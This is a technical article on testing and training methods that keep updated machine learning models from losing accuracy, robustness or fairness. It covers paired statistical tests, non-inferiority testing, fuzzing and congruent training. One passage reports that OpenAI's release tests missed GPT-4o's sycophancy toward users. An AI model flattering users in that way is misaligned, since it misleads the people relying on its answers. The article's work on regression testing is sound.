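Developers have more reason to look for grading errors when a score falls than when it rises. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 3% of safe answers and wrongly passes 3% of unsafe ones. A team that rereads only the failures will correct the wrongly failed answers but miss the wrongly passed ones, so the corrected score will make the new model look safer than it is. The team could avoid this by also rereading a random sample of passes, for both the old and the new version.

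## How to detect regressions that accuracy misses

To detect a non-functional regression, a team has to test the old and new versions for the property in question and decide whether any difference is real and large enough to matter. The team does much of this work before running the tests.

### Setting up the comparison

The team first names the properties it wants to keep. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists six risks for language models built into products such as clinical research software: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, unfairness, misuse by attackers, and instability when something changes. A risk like unfairness is easier to test when it is described in terms of the product. Zhou gives the example of an assistant that offers fuller guidance to large academic centres than to small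 community sites. A team can check for that by asking the same questions on behalf of both and comparing the answers.

The team then sets a tolerance τ for each property. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points for accuracy, about the smallest tolerance its tests could support, and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. Checking a smaller tolerance takes more test data, so a team that sets τ at half a point may not have enough.

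Finally, the team freezes the tests by storing the inputs, correct answers, scoring program and all the settings, and runs both versions of the model on the same tests. It should save each version's answer to every input as well as the total scores.

### Sample size and paired answers

Suppose a test set includes 100 people from one group, and the model is right about 90% of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from testing only a sample of people, is

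√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of people) = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. If an update lowers the group's accuracy by 3 points, the drop is no larger than the typical sampling error, and the team can't tell it from chance. Cutting the error to 1 point takes 900 people, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample. The problem is worst for small minorities, who usually supply the fewest test inputs.

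A team can learn much more from the same data by comparing the two versions input by input. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, and an update breaks 22 of those and fixes 10 others. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.8%. If the team treats the two scores as coming from unrelated samples, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 1.2-point drop looks like chance.

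But the two versions had the same result on 968 of the inputs, so those inputs don't show which version is better. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 32 inputs whose results changed. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the probability of 22 or more breaks would be about 2.5%. This is fairly good evidence of a real loss.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this test for compressed language models. In one experiment, doing part of an eight-billion-weight model's internal calculations at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points across about 25,000 questions. If the two versions were equally accurate, a result at least this bad would occur about once in 59,000 tries.

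They also reran the original model unchanged, or with only the hardware or the serving software changed. Tiny rounding differences switched 1.3% to 2.8% of answers between right and wrong, so comparing the old model with itself is as useful here as in tests of attacks. The number of switched answers also poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. One 8-bit version switched 8.7% of answers without losing accuracy, while the version that lost 0.79 points switched 9.0%.

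Kübler and colleagues report that their method can detect drops as small as 0.3 points, but the evidence for that figure is weaker. They combined the results of several benchmarks in three ways and counted a loss as significant if any of the three gave a p-value below 5%. For the 0.3-point drop, the p-values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. With three tests at a 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 15%. Dividing the threshold by three, to about 1.7%, would keep that chance to at most 5%, but then none of the three results would be significant.

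### False alarms from many tests

The same problem grows with every property and group that a team adds. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a loss when nothing has changed. A team that checks four properties in each of five groups runs 20 tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must meet a threshold of 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. But the earlier result of 22 breaks and 10 fixes, at 2.5%, would no longer count as a loss. Because the correction misses more harmful updates, it suits a team choosing which alarms to investigate better than one deciding whether to release.

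### Showing that a property has survived

A test that finds no significant loss may simply have been too small to find one. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by starting from the opposite assumption. It assumes that the new version is worse by at least τ, and the version passes only if the data contradict that. *Multiple testing* (2026) describes its use for a new drug, which researchers accept if it is not worse than the standard drug by more than a margin they have fixed in advance. In a large sample, a new version passes the test at the 5% level if

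measured change − 1.645 × standard error > −τ

The left side is roughly the worst change that is still plausible given the data. The two kinds of test can give opposite results, as in this example with τ at 3 points:

| Test set | Broken | Fixed | Measured change | Worst plausible change | Significant loss? | Shown to be within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs | 22 | 10 | −1.2 points | −2.1 points | Yes | Yes |
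| 100 inputs | 3 | 3 | 0 points | −4.0 points | No | No |

On 1,000 inputs, the team finds a real loss and also shows that it is small enough to accept. On 100 inputs, it measures no loss at all but can't rule out one of 4 points. (With only six changed answers, the figure of 4 is approximate.)

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates how often a team would release a harmful update if it blocked only statistically significant losses. If the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the test is small enough to have a standard error of 10 points, the team would release the update 56% of the time. With a non-inferiority test, it would do so less than once in 1,000 times.

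They also simulated an update that affected 32 groups of users, with 512 test examples for each. One group lost 2.2 points, against a tolerance of 2, and all the others gained. Under a rule of releasing the update unless a test found significant harm, with the usual correction for 32 tests, the update was released in 99.7% of trials, compared with 92.7% when the harmed group was the only one. Adding groups made a harmful release more likely because the correction required stronger evidence of harm in each group. With a non-inferiority test, the update was released in only 2.6% of trials. This test needs no such correction, because a harmful update has to pass it for the group it harms and has at most a 5% chance of doing so. The simulated loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.2 points, so most of these releases would have done little harm, but a team using the first rule could not know that.

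This protection often rejects good updates. If a safe update has a 90% chance of passing in each of eight groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 43% chance of passing in all of them. Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their method on small networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images for each digit and a tolerance of 3 points. Every proposed update failed, including some that raised average accuracy.

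This result is largely due to the choice of formula. The formula holds for any pattern of scores, but with 36 images it subtracts about 41 points from the measured change. To pass, an update would have had to improve by 38 points on every digit, which is impossible for networks that were already about 95% accurate. An update that left accuracy unchanged would need about 6,700 images per digit to pass. The large-sample formula would need only about 150 if the update changed the result on 5% of the images. Its error rate is approximate, but for most products that is a reasonable trade-off for needing fewer images.

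The procedure keeps the old model if the evidence is insufficient. This is a sensible default when the old model still works well, but a bank whose fraud detector misses this year's thefts loses money every day it waits. Because a failed test of this kind does not show that the update is harmful, the bank should treat it as a reason to collect more data.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

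Developers usually train several new versions, with different data or settings, and propose the one that scores best, but the best score is usually partly luck. In another simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, all 100 candidates were slightly too harmful to release. When any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test could replace the old model, a harmful one did so in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. It is simpler to choose one candidate using development data, then test it once on data not used to choose it.

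Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this kind of luck misleads developers. In five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that scored higher on the data used to select them matched the old model or did worse on data that Sunaryono had set aside. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% among those with gains of more than two points. In medicine, researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the slow decline that follows from approving many such updates.

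Sunaryono's remedy divides the selection data into three parts. It picks the best candidate on two parts, measures its gain on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used to measure the gain. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection, but it also rejects small real improvements. The study measured ordinary performance, and most of its models were older kinds of classifier, such as decision trees, so its rates are a poor estimate for robustness or fairness in neural networks. However, the same bias affects any property that a team uses to choose between candidates.

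### Comparing versions on altered inputs

All these methods need a test that measures the property. Testers can create one from a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how a model's output should respond to a known change in the input. For example, a positive film review should still count as positive after someone adds a typo, and should usually become negative after someone inserts "not" in the right place. The altered text needs no new label, because the tester only checks whether the output followed the rule.

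Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built a tool that uses such rules to compare successive versions of a text classifier. It alters a set of labelled texts once and stores the results, so that it can test every later version on the same inputs. For each rule, it takes the texts that both versions classify correctly before alteration and calculates how often each version follows the rule on the altered texts. Using only these shared texts keeps a more accurate version from scoring lower because it also classified harder texts correctly. If the new version's pass rate falls too far below the old one's, the tool reports a regression, and for the more serious rules it automatically blocks the release.

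Hossain and colleagues tested ten rules on four versions of a language classifier: the original, a retrained version, a smaller model distilled from the retrained one, and the smaller model quantized to eight bits. Their tool made 81 comparisons and reported 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 came from rules about extra spaces, capital letters and typing errors. In the tests specific to film reviews, one pass rate fell by 4.8 points and the tool did not report it, so a clean result depends on the tool's threshold as well as on the model.

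In the most striking case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among the 7,513 texts that both versions classified correctly, the share that kept the same answer after the tool added spaces fell from 69% to 45%, a drop too large to be due to chance with so many texts.

The weakness of the starting model may explain part of the fall in stability. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would give about 33% and the model's 46% accuracy was poor. A model that answers "neither" to every question is right about a third of the time, and extra spaces never change its answer. The old model was not that extreme, since extra spaces changed 31% of its answers. But if it gave one answer much more often than the others, it would often have repeated that answer on the altered text. Restricting the comparison to texts it got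 right would then have exaggerated its stability, because many of those would be texts for which its most frequent answer happened to be correct. A company that replaces a good model might therefore see a smaller fall. Hossain and colleagues do not report how often each version gave each answer, which would help to settle this.

The weak start is only part of the explanation. The new model kept its correct answer on only 45% of the altered texts, which is a serious fault however the old model performed. Distillation also caused more of the reported regressions than retraining did, even though it was compared against the better, retrained model, while quantization caused only one regression.

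### Searching for inputs that the update broke

A frozen set of tests covers only the changes its designers chose. Regression fuzzing instead searches for inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *DiffGAN* (2024) describes DRFuzz, a tool that does this for image classifiers. DRFuzz alters existing images, called seeds, using various rules. It scores each rule and more often uses those that have produced the most varied failures. A separate network, trained to distinguish real images from artificial ones, discards unrealistic results, which could otherwise fill the search with images that nobody would expect a model to recognise.

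DRFuzz found more such inputs than an earlier tool, DiffChaser. However, *DiffGAN* criticises DRFuzz for staying close to its seeds, which limits the number and variety of failures it can find. *DiffGAN* presents a rival method, so its criticism may be biased, but the limitation follows from DRFuzz's design. If the seeds include no photographs taken at night, small alterations are unlikely to produce one.

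The number of failures a fuzzer finds is also weak evidence of whether the new model is worse overall. The fuzzer searches only for inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and the reverse search might find just as many. It would find plenty even between two copies of a network that differ only in their random seed. Fuzzing is therefore better for showing engineers what kind of input an update has broken than for deciding whether to release it. To judge how common the problem is, they need to compare the models on an ordinary sample of that kind of input, where either could turn out to be better.

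### When checking answers is expensive

Running two models on a million inputs is easy, but finding out which answers are right may take a lot of work. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will return to intensive care. A doctor may need 10 to 15 minutes to check each prediction, so reviewing 1,000 patients would take at least 160 hours.

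The team can save most of this work if it only wants to know whether accuracy has fallen. When both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs don't affect the difference in accuracy. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) therefore labels only the inputs on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 400 of 10,000 patients, checking those 400 gives the same difference in accuracy as checking all 10,000. The method then either certifies that any loss is within the tolerance or reports a regression. It does not work for calibration, because two versions can give the same answer with very different confidence.

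A labelled test set can be used to check more releases if each new version rarely disagrees with the last. According to *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019), if they disagree on fewer than 10% of inputs, about 29,000 examples are enough to check 32 successive releases to within one percentage point of accuracy, about a tenth of what a simpler method needs. If developers use the result of each check to design the next version, they need 67,000 examples, because the new versions gradually adapt to the test.

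If the team can't check every disagreement, it has to choose among them. RiskBlend ranks inputs by how likely they are to be negative flips. An input ranks higher if its predicted probability changed a lot or crossed the line between yes and no, if it resembles known negative flips, or if its closest training examples have changed. Srinivasan and Raphael tested RiskBlend with five kinds of classifier on four datasets about banking, income, hospital readmission and credit. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how early the negative flips appeared in it, with random order scoring about 0.5. RiskBlend's average score on each dataset was between 0.86 and 0.96, and it came first in all 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and type of update. A standard method, which starts with the new model's least confident answers, scored 0.13 to 0.22 lower on average.

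RiskBlend had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only method that used the old model. With only two possible answers, every negative flip is a disagreement between the versions. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, a tester who checked only those, in any order, would find every negative flip and score about 0.95. The results are therefore good evidence for using the old model in the search, but they don't show that RiskBlend's more complicated ranking beats a plain list of disagreements. The study also left out deep neural networks.

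When a system combines several learned modules, testing the whole system takes the most effort. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, studied simulated robots with separate modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing an object. When a team replaces one module, it can test that module alone or rerun the complete task. On 48 updates, testing modules alone led to the right decision 75% of the time, the same as full retesting. Running the full test only when the modules' scores were close raised this to 81.25%, with half as much testing as full retesting. The improvement amounts to only three decisions, so the evidence is stronger for the reduction in testing than for the gain in accuracy.

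### Errors in the test program

A difference between two test results may come from the program that runs the test. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns to predict what happens next in a video. Each of 506 tests paired a physically possible video with an impossible one, such as one of a solid object passing through a barrier. The model's prediction error should be lower for the possible video. The researchers ran every test under four settings, which varied how much of the video the model used for its predictions, and counted how many settings gave the right answer. Their method, TetraState, compares these counts before and after a change.

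While checking their own code, researchers found that the test program had been averaging meaningless zeros into the model's scores. Correcting this, with the model's weights unchanged, moved accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5% but changed the outcomes of 11 tests. Three of those tests went from right under all four settings to wrong under all four.

They then deliberately changed the program's rule for how much video to include. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, to 51.1%, but 214 of the 506 outcomes changed, 114 for the worse and 100 for the better. The model got 228 of 470 tests right before the change and 226 of 442 after. The totals differ because accuracy excluded tests on which the four settings split two against two, and there were more of these after the change. Accuracy therefore rose even though the model got fewer tests right. Comparing only the majority answer for each test would have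 missed 43 of the 114 changes for the worse.

The figure of 214 is probably higher than most teams would see. V-JEPA 2 did no better on these tests than the 50% expected from choosing between two videos at random, so small changes in scoring could easily reverse its choices. Huo and colleagues also defined their comparison after seeing both changes and tried it on only one model. But a team that tested its old model before the correction of the zeros and its new model afterward would have blamed the new model for changes caused by the test program. Teams should therefore record the version of the test program with every result and rerun the old model whenever the program changes.

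### Losses that nobody thought to measure

A set of tests can reveal losses only in the properties it measures, however careful the statistics. OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because they did not measure it.

Experts who talk to a new version without a fixed script can notice a fault that nobody has named, as some of OpenAI's testers began to do with GPT-4o. But they see few conversations. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who has 200 conversations has only an 18% chance of encountering it. With ten such testers, there is an 86% chance that at least one will encounter it, though that person may not recognise it. An impression also has no standard error, so it is hard to weigh against a measured gain. It is most useful as the basis for a test. If several experts find the new version too agreeable, the team can write 500 prompts in which a user is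 plainly wrong, run both versions on them, and compare the answers in pairs.

In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and extends the release only if the results are good. This limits how many people a bad update can harm, and it tests the model on real inputs that the designers of the frozen tests may not have anticipated. However, the estimates for small groups are still imprecise. If a company with a million users starts with 1% of them, a minority that makes up 2% of users will supply only about 200 people, and a measured accuracy of 90% in that group has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The company can learn more by also running the old version on the same live inputs, without showing its answers to users, and having people check the cases where the two versions disagree.

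Monitoring continues the comparison after release. The main difficulty is that live inputs arrive without correct answers. *Suitability Filter* (2025) estimates how likely the classifier is to be correct on each input, then uses a non-inferiority test to check whether the average estimate on users' data is at most a fixed margin below the average on the original test data. This can warn a team that a model is no longer suited to its users. But if the estimate depends on the model's own confidence, it may miss an update that makes the model more confident in its wrong answers. A team should therefore check the estimate every month by having people label a small random sample of live cases.

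Companies that build products on another company's model have a further reason to monitor it. Zhou points out that the provider may release a new version that changes the product's behavior even though the product's own code stays the same. A hospital software company, for example, can run its frozen tests on the model every night and compare each answer with the one from the version it last approved. If the provider still offers that version, the company can return to it while it investigates any losses.

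## Training methods that limit regressions

A team that finds a regression before release can keep the old version, but it then gives up the update's improvements. It can instead train or adjust the new version to regress less. Many methods do this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the new model close to the old one on certain inputs.

### Positive-congruent training

Yan and colleagues call their method positive-congruent training, because the new model should agree with the old one where the old one was right. For each training image, they use

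loss = ordinary loss + λ × (α + β × *r*) × distance from the old model

where *r* is 1 if the old model classifies the image correctly and 0 if not. The ordinary loss is high when the new model gives the correct label a low probability. The distance compares the two models' raw scores for each class, before the network turns them into probabilities, and equals half the sum of the squared differences. The weight α applies to every image, β adds weight where the old model was right, and λ sets how much the whole penalty counts. In the main experiments, λ and α were 1 and β was 5.

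Suppose the old model gives a photograph a score of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the new model gives both a 2. The squared differences are 4 and 1, and the distance is half their sum, 2.5. If the photograph shows a cat, the old model was right, so the distance is multiplied by 6 and the penalty is 15. If it shows a dog, the old model was wrong and the penalty is 2.5.

When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet, this penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Setting α to 0 and β to 1, so that the new model imitated only correct answers, gave a negative flip rate of 5.25%, compared with 2.75% when both were 1. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour on all images to avoid negative flips. Setting β too high, at 20, raised the error rate to 33.55% and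 the negative flip rate to 6.94%, which is higher than with no penalty.

### Better accuracy with worse robustness

Preventing ordinary negative flips can ruin a model's robustness. Angioni and colleagues showed this with their seven attack-resistant CIFAR-10 classifiers, numbered from least to most robust. In one update, they replaced model 2 with model 5, either unchanged or after fine-tuning it for 12 passes over 40,000 training images:

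| Version | Test error | Negative flips | Robust error | Newly attackable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 (old) | 15.48% | – | 44.05% | – |
| Model 5, unchanged | 12.89% | 3.27% | 40.65% | 5.25% |
| Model 5, positive-congruent training | 5.35% | 1.12% | 84.05% | 40.35% |
| Model 5, the same training on attacked images | 8.81% | 1.65% | 47.00% | 8.35% |
| Model 5, robustness-congruent training | 11.81% | 2.27% | 40.45% | 4.85% |

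Positive-congruent training more than halved model 5's test error and cut its negative flips by about two-thirds. But it also doubled the robust error, and 40% of the images used to test model 2 became attackable.

The likely reason is that positive-congruent training uses only clean images. Adversarial training had taught model 5 to rely less on features that an attacker can easily reverse. Fine-tuning on clean images makes these features useful again, because they lower the ordinary loss and the training doesn't penalise relying on them. Shafahi and colleagues found the same loss of robustness when they retrained a robust network on clean images.

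The penalty does not prevent this, even though model 2 was fairly robust, because the penalty compares the two models only on the original image. In the earlier example with two features, suppose the old model gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and ignores the weak one, while the new model ignores the strong feature and gives the weak one a weight of 10. For an unaltered input labelled +1, both models compute a sum of 1, so the distance between their outputs is zero. After an attacker shifts each feature by 0.2, the old model's sum falls to 0.8 and the new model's falls to −1.

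### Robustness-congruent training

An obvious remedy is to compute the same loss on attacked images. This prevented most of the damage, but model 5 still ended up less robust than if Angioni and colleagues had left it alone. They therefore developed robustness-congruent adversarial training, which uses a different loss:

loss = γ × ordinary loss + α × distance from the source model + β × *r* × distance from the old model

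All three terms use an altered image, and *r* is now 1 if the old model classifies that altered image correctly. Training starts from the source model, an existing, more robust model, which in this case is model 5. The new version therefore stays close to the better model on every image, and close to the old model only where the old model was right. The three weights add up to 1, and γ was 0.05 or 0.1 in the settings that Angioni and colleagues tried, so most of the weight went to agreement with the two existing models.

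The algorithm begins with a copy of the source model and repeats three steps for each batch of images:

1. Search for the alteration of each image, within the allowed limit, that most increases the loss.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

An exact search would take too long, so Angioni and colleagues used a single attack step from a random starting point. The attack targets the model being trained, so the old model might classify the altered image correctly but fail against an attack designed for the old model. The third term can therefore preserve the old model's behaviour on images where it was vulnerable to attack.

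On the update from model 2 to model 5, robustness-congruent training lowered test error by about one point and left robust error almost unchanged. Angioni and colleagues ranked the methods by the sum of ordinary and robustness negative flips, and their method came first in eight of ten CIFAR-10 updates. In one of the other two, when model 3 replaced model 2, positive-congruent training on attacked images had a lower sum, 5.56% against 8.34%. In the other, when model 7 replaced model 6, using model 7 unchanged was best, and robustness-congruent training raised the share of newly attackable images from 4.00% to 5.00%. On ImageNet, robustness-congruent training came first in two of four updates, tied in one and narrowly lost the other.

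Across the ten CIFAR-10 updates, the method cut the average share of newly attackable images only from 4.93% to 4.75%, while the sampling error for a single update is about half a point. Its clearer benefit was reducing ordinary negative flips by one point on average without the collapse in robustness that positive-congruent training caused. On ImageNet, the share of newly attackable images fell somewhat more, from 2.44% to 1.88%. When Angioni and colleagues applied the method to four ImageNet updates in a row, each still made between 1.6% and 2.0% of the images newly attackable. In an earlier version of the paper, they state that the method mitigates the regression of robustness but does not completely prevent it.

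### The consistency theorem

Angioni and colleagues also prove that a learning method can still benefit from more data under a limit on regressions. The best model is the one with the lowest error on future inputs among all models of a certain kind, such as networks with a given architecture, that break no more than a share ε of the answers the old model got right. A team can't identify this model because it has only a sample of data. It can only choose the model that does best on its training examples while roughly keeping to the limit on those examples.

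By the theorem, as the number of examples grows, the chosen model's error approaches that of the best permitted model, and its share of broken answers falls to ε or below. The possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. This rate is the same as without the limit on broken answers. The result also holds under attack if an answer counts as right only when it is right under the worst permitted alteration.

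The theorem guarantees nothing about any single input, because ε limits only an average. If the old model was right for 900,000 users and ε is 1%, the new model may be wrong for 9,000 of them, and they could all belong to one group. More data also does not help if the limit rules out a much better model.

The proof also assumes that training finds the best model for the examples, which ordinary deep network training does not guarantee. It further assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the examples, which is no longer true if fraudsters change their methods after the update.

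### Choosing settings to limit unfair regression

Developers can also limit regressions through their choice of training settings, without changing the loss. They usually try several settings and keep the model with the lowest error. They can instead set a limit on how much the error may rise, keeping it small, and choose the model within that limit that has the least unfair regression (the difference between groups in the share of previously correct answers that the update makes wrong). Buselli reduced unfair regression partly through tuning.

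Suppose three settings give these results:

| Setting | Error | Unfair regression |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0% | 20 points |
| Second | 9.3% | 8 points |
| Third | 10.5% | 2 points |

If the team accepts error up to half a point above the lowest, it chooses the second setting. It should then measure unfair regression again on new data, because the chosen model's result may be partly due to luck.

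Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap does not replace this. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* found that models within a small error tolerance usually differed on a share of decisions well above that tolerance. In one comparison, a model optimised for similar rates of favourable decisions changed the decision for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, so these figures do not measure unfair regression, but they show how unevenly a fairness improvement can affect people. A larger tolerance also changed decisions for people whose outcomes were easier to predict, which is a reason to keep the allowed rise in error small.

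### Combining the old and new models

Some methods combine two finished models. Weight interpolation, the subject of *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), sets each weight somewhere between its old and new values:

combined weight = (1 − *t*) × old weight + *t* × new weight

Setting *t* to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. In the earlier example of the faulty device, fine-tuning raised the weight on the weak feature from 0 to 30 while the strong feature kept a weight of 1, and robust accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. With *t* at 0.2, the weight on the weak feature is 6, and the model still handles the faulty device because any positive weight is enough for that. On ordinary inputs labelled +1, its sum after the worst shift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so robust accuracy stays at 100%. With *t* at 0.5, the weight is 15 and robust accuracy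 is again 0%, so a team has to test several values of *t*.

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, averaging weights beat plain fine-tuning on CLIP, which suggests that interpolation can also work in large networks. It takes almost no extra compute and produces a model no slower than the original. However, the two models must have the same architecture and usually a common starting point. Networks trained from different random weights may use different neurons for the same feature, so averaging their weights tends to produce a useless model.

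Combining the old and repaired models' outputs avoids this restriction. This is a form of post-processing, which You and colleagues consider a promising way to limit the side effects of repair. A simple version averages the two models' probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the old model gives the right one a probability of 70% while the repaired model gives it 40%. The average is 55%, which prevents a negative flip. But if the old model gave the right answer only 5% and the repaired model gives it 80%, the average is 42.5%, so the combined prediction is still wrong and the repair is lost. Running both models also roughly doubles the computation needed for each prediction.

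Yan and colleagues tested a version in which the old and new models were each an ensemble of 16 ResNet-18 networks with averaged outputs. Replacing one ensemble with the other produced negative flips on only 1.70% of ImageNet images, although the two had only their training data in common. The error rate was also lower, at 25.98%. Adding networks soon stopped improving the error rate but kept reducing the negative flip rate, probably because averaging cancels out much of the random variation between training runs. But an ensemble of 16 needs about 16 times as much computing for every prediction, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

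### Fujitsu's car images

Repairing a model without breaking any of its correct answers is harder than reducing the number that break. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt at Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company. The network sorted 10,186 photographs of cars into seven classes, and the repair was meant to improve its results on one kind of photograph without breaking any correct answers for that kind.

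NeuRecoverLite searches for new values for a few suspect weights, much as Arachne does. It gives a candidate repair a higher score for fixing a larger share of failures and for keeping a larger share of correct answers, and a setting determines how much keeping correct answers counts. In the strictest version, a repair scores zero if it causes an error on even one image in a sample that the network had classified correctly.

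Nakagawa and colleagues ran each of 66 combinations of settings ten times. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid making some correct answers wrong. For photographs of the front or back of a car, they avoided both kinds of regression but gained little accuracy. The gain was even smaller when such photographs were rare in the original training data and became common later. When they prevented every regression on both the training and test data, the tool corrected the answer for at most one image.

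Even these results may be optimistic, because Nakagawa and colleagues searched for settings by hand and highlight those with the fewest regressions on the test data. Some of the 66 combinations would look good by luck. They warn that regressions on unknown data are inherently difficult to prevent, but see value in preventing them on known data, since a customer may require proof that a reported problem is gone.

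Counterintuitively, checking each candidate repair against 1,000 images the network already handled correctly, instead of 500, led to more regressions. The score counts the share of correct answers kept, so doubling the number of images halves the effect of each broken answer. In the experiment with photographs of fronts and backs, one broken answer lowered the score by 6 ÷ 500 = 0.012 points with the smaller sample and 0.006 with the larger one. Fixing one more failure could then more easily offset breaking a correct answer. The score also counts all repairs equally, which favours common, easy failures over rare or difficult ones.

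### Provable repair

Provable repair mathematically guarantees a narrow property. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method that guarantees individual fairness, meaning that the model gives the same answer to two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age.

ProF takes 100 people from the training data and considers every version of each with the sensitive attribute changed. It works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value for all versions of a person. For example, if one input lies between 0 and 8 and another between −1 and 1, a neuron that adds the first to six times the second must lie between −6 and 14. ProF first trains the earlier layers to narrow these ranges. It then calculates a small change to the last layer that gives all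 versions of each person the same yes-or-no output.

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, using data on income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing. Before repair, an average of 9.22% of the 100 people could get a different answer if their sensitive attribute changed; after repair, none could. Across the full datasets, where the guarantee does not apply, ProF reduced the share from 10.56% to 0.43%. The strongest rival method reduced it to 3.02% and lowered accuracy more than ProF did. ProF's repair took about 18 seconds.

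ProF lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points on average, so it must have turned at least that share of answers from right to wrong. A team that sets δ at half a point would reject many of these repairs on accuracy alone. The team might still accept the loss as a trade-off, particularly for the model that predicts reoffending, whose answer could change with age for 42% of the people in the repair set.

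Individual fairness is a weak guarantee by itself, because a model that approves everyone satisfies it. In the German credit data, about 70% of people are good credit risks, so such a model would be right about 70% of the time. ProF's repaired models for that dataset were 69.67% accurate and showed no individual unfairness in any test, so they may have given almost everyone the same answer. The guarantee doesn't ensure group fairness either, since a model can ignore sex and still reject women more often because of their job histories. It applies only to the repaired version, so the team has to check it again after the next update.

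An earlier method, *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), offers a similar guarantee for robustness. It uses the fact that if two nearby inputs produce very different outputs, the output must change steeply somewhere between them. For example, if two inputs no more than 0.2 apart have outputs that differ by more than 0.1, the slope must exceed 0.5 at some point between them. REGLO searches for such steep regions and calculates the smallest change to the last layer's weights that brings the slope there within the limit. For networks made of linear pieces, the guarantee covers every input in a chosen region, including untested ones. However, it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, only that it is stable.

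### The cost of staying close to the old model

The main objection to these methods is that a new model tied to an old one may inherit its faults and improve more slowly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, copying the old model avoids all negative flips but brings no improvement. Their results show a milder version of this trade-off in an update that used a larger network and more training data. Without a penalty, the new model had an error rate of 23.81% and negative flips on 3.56% of the images. With the penalty, negative flips fell to 2.44%, but the error rate rose to 27.90%. The share of images that went from wrong to right fell from about 15.1% to 10.2%. For each new mistake the penalty prevented, it also prevented about four corrections.

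The penalty can also preserve a shortcut that produces correct answers. The skin cancer network that relied on surgeons' ink marks was often right, so positive-congruent training would give its correct answers extra weight and could pass that reliance on to its successor. Groups for which the old model was less accurate may benefit least. If it was right for 90% of one group and 50% of another, the extra weight β would protect only those shares of each group's answers.

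These problems are partly avoidable. A team can apply the penalty only to images that don't show a known fault, or increase β for the group the model serves worse. Robustness-congruent training reduces the old model's influence by using a better model as the main reference. But Angioni and colleagues warn that limiting flips can raise the ordinary or robust error, perhaps more noticeably when the new model is more accurate or robust.

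The penalty is most useful when the old and new models are about equally good. Between the two copies of ResNet-18, it prevented negative flips on about 4% of the images and raised the error rate by only 0.18 points. It suits routine retraining of a model that already works well, but is a poor choice for replacing a bad one.

These methods vary widely in how much computation they need. Positive-congruent training needs the old model's scores for every training image, which a team can calculate once and store if it does not alter the images during training. Robustness-congruent training creates new altered images at every step, so it has to run the attack, the old model and the source model each time. A single-step attack adds roughly one extra training calculation per batch, and a 50-step attack would add about 50.

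The methods also need data and access that a team may not have. Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned each CIFAR-10 model on 40,000 labelled images. Fujitsu's team used the simpler version of its repair tool because nobody had recorded the network's training history. A company that builds on another firm's chat model and receives only its text answers can't interpolate the weights or match the raw scores.

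## What these regressions mean for deployment

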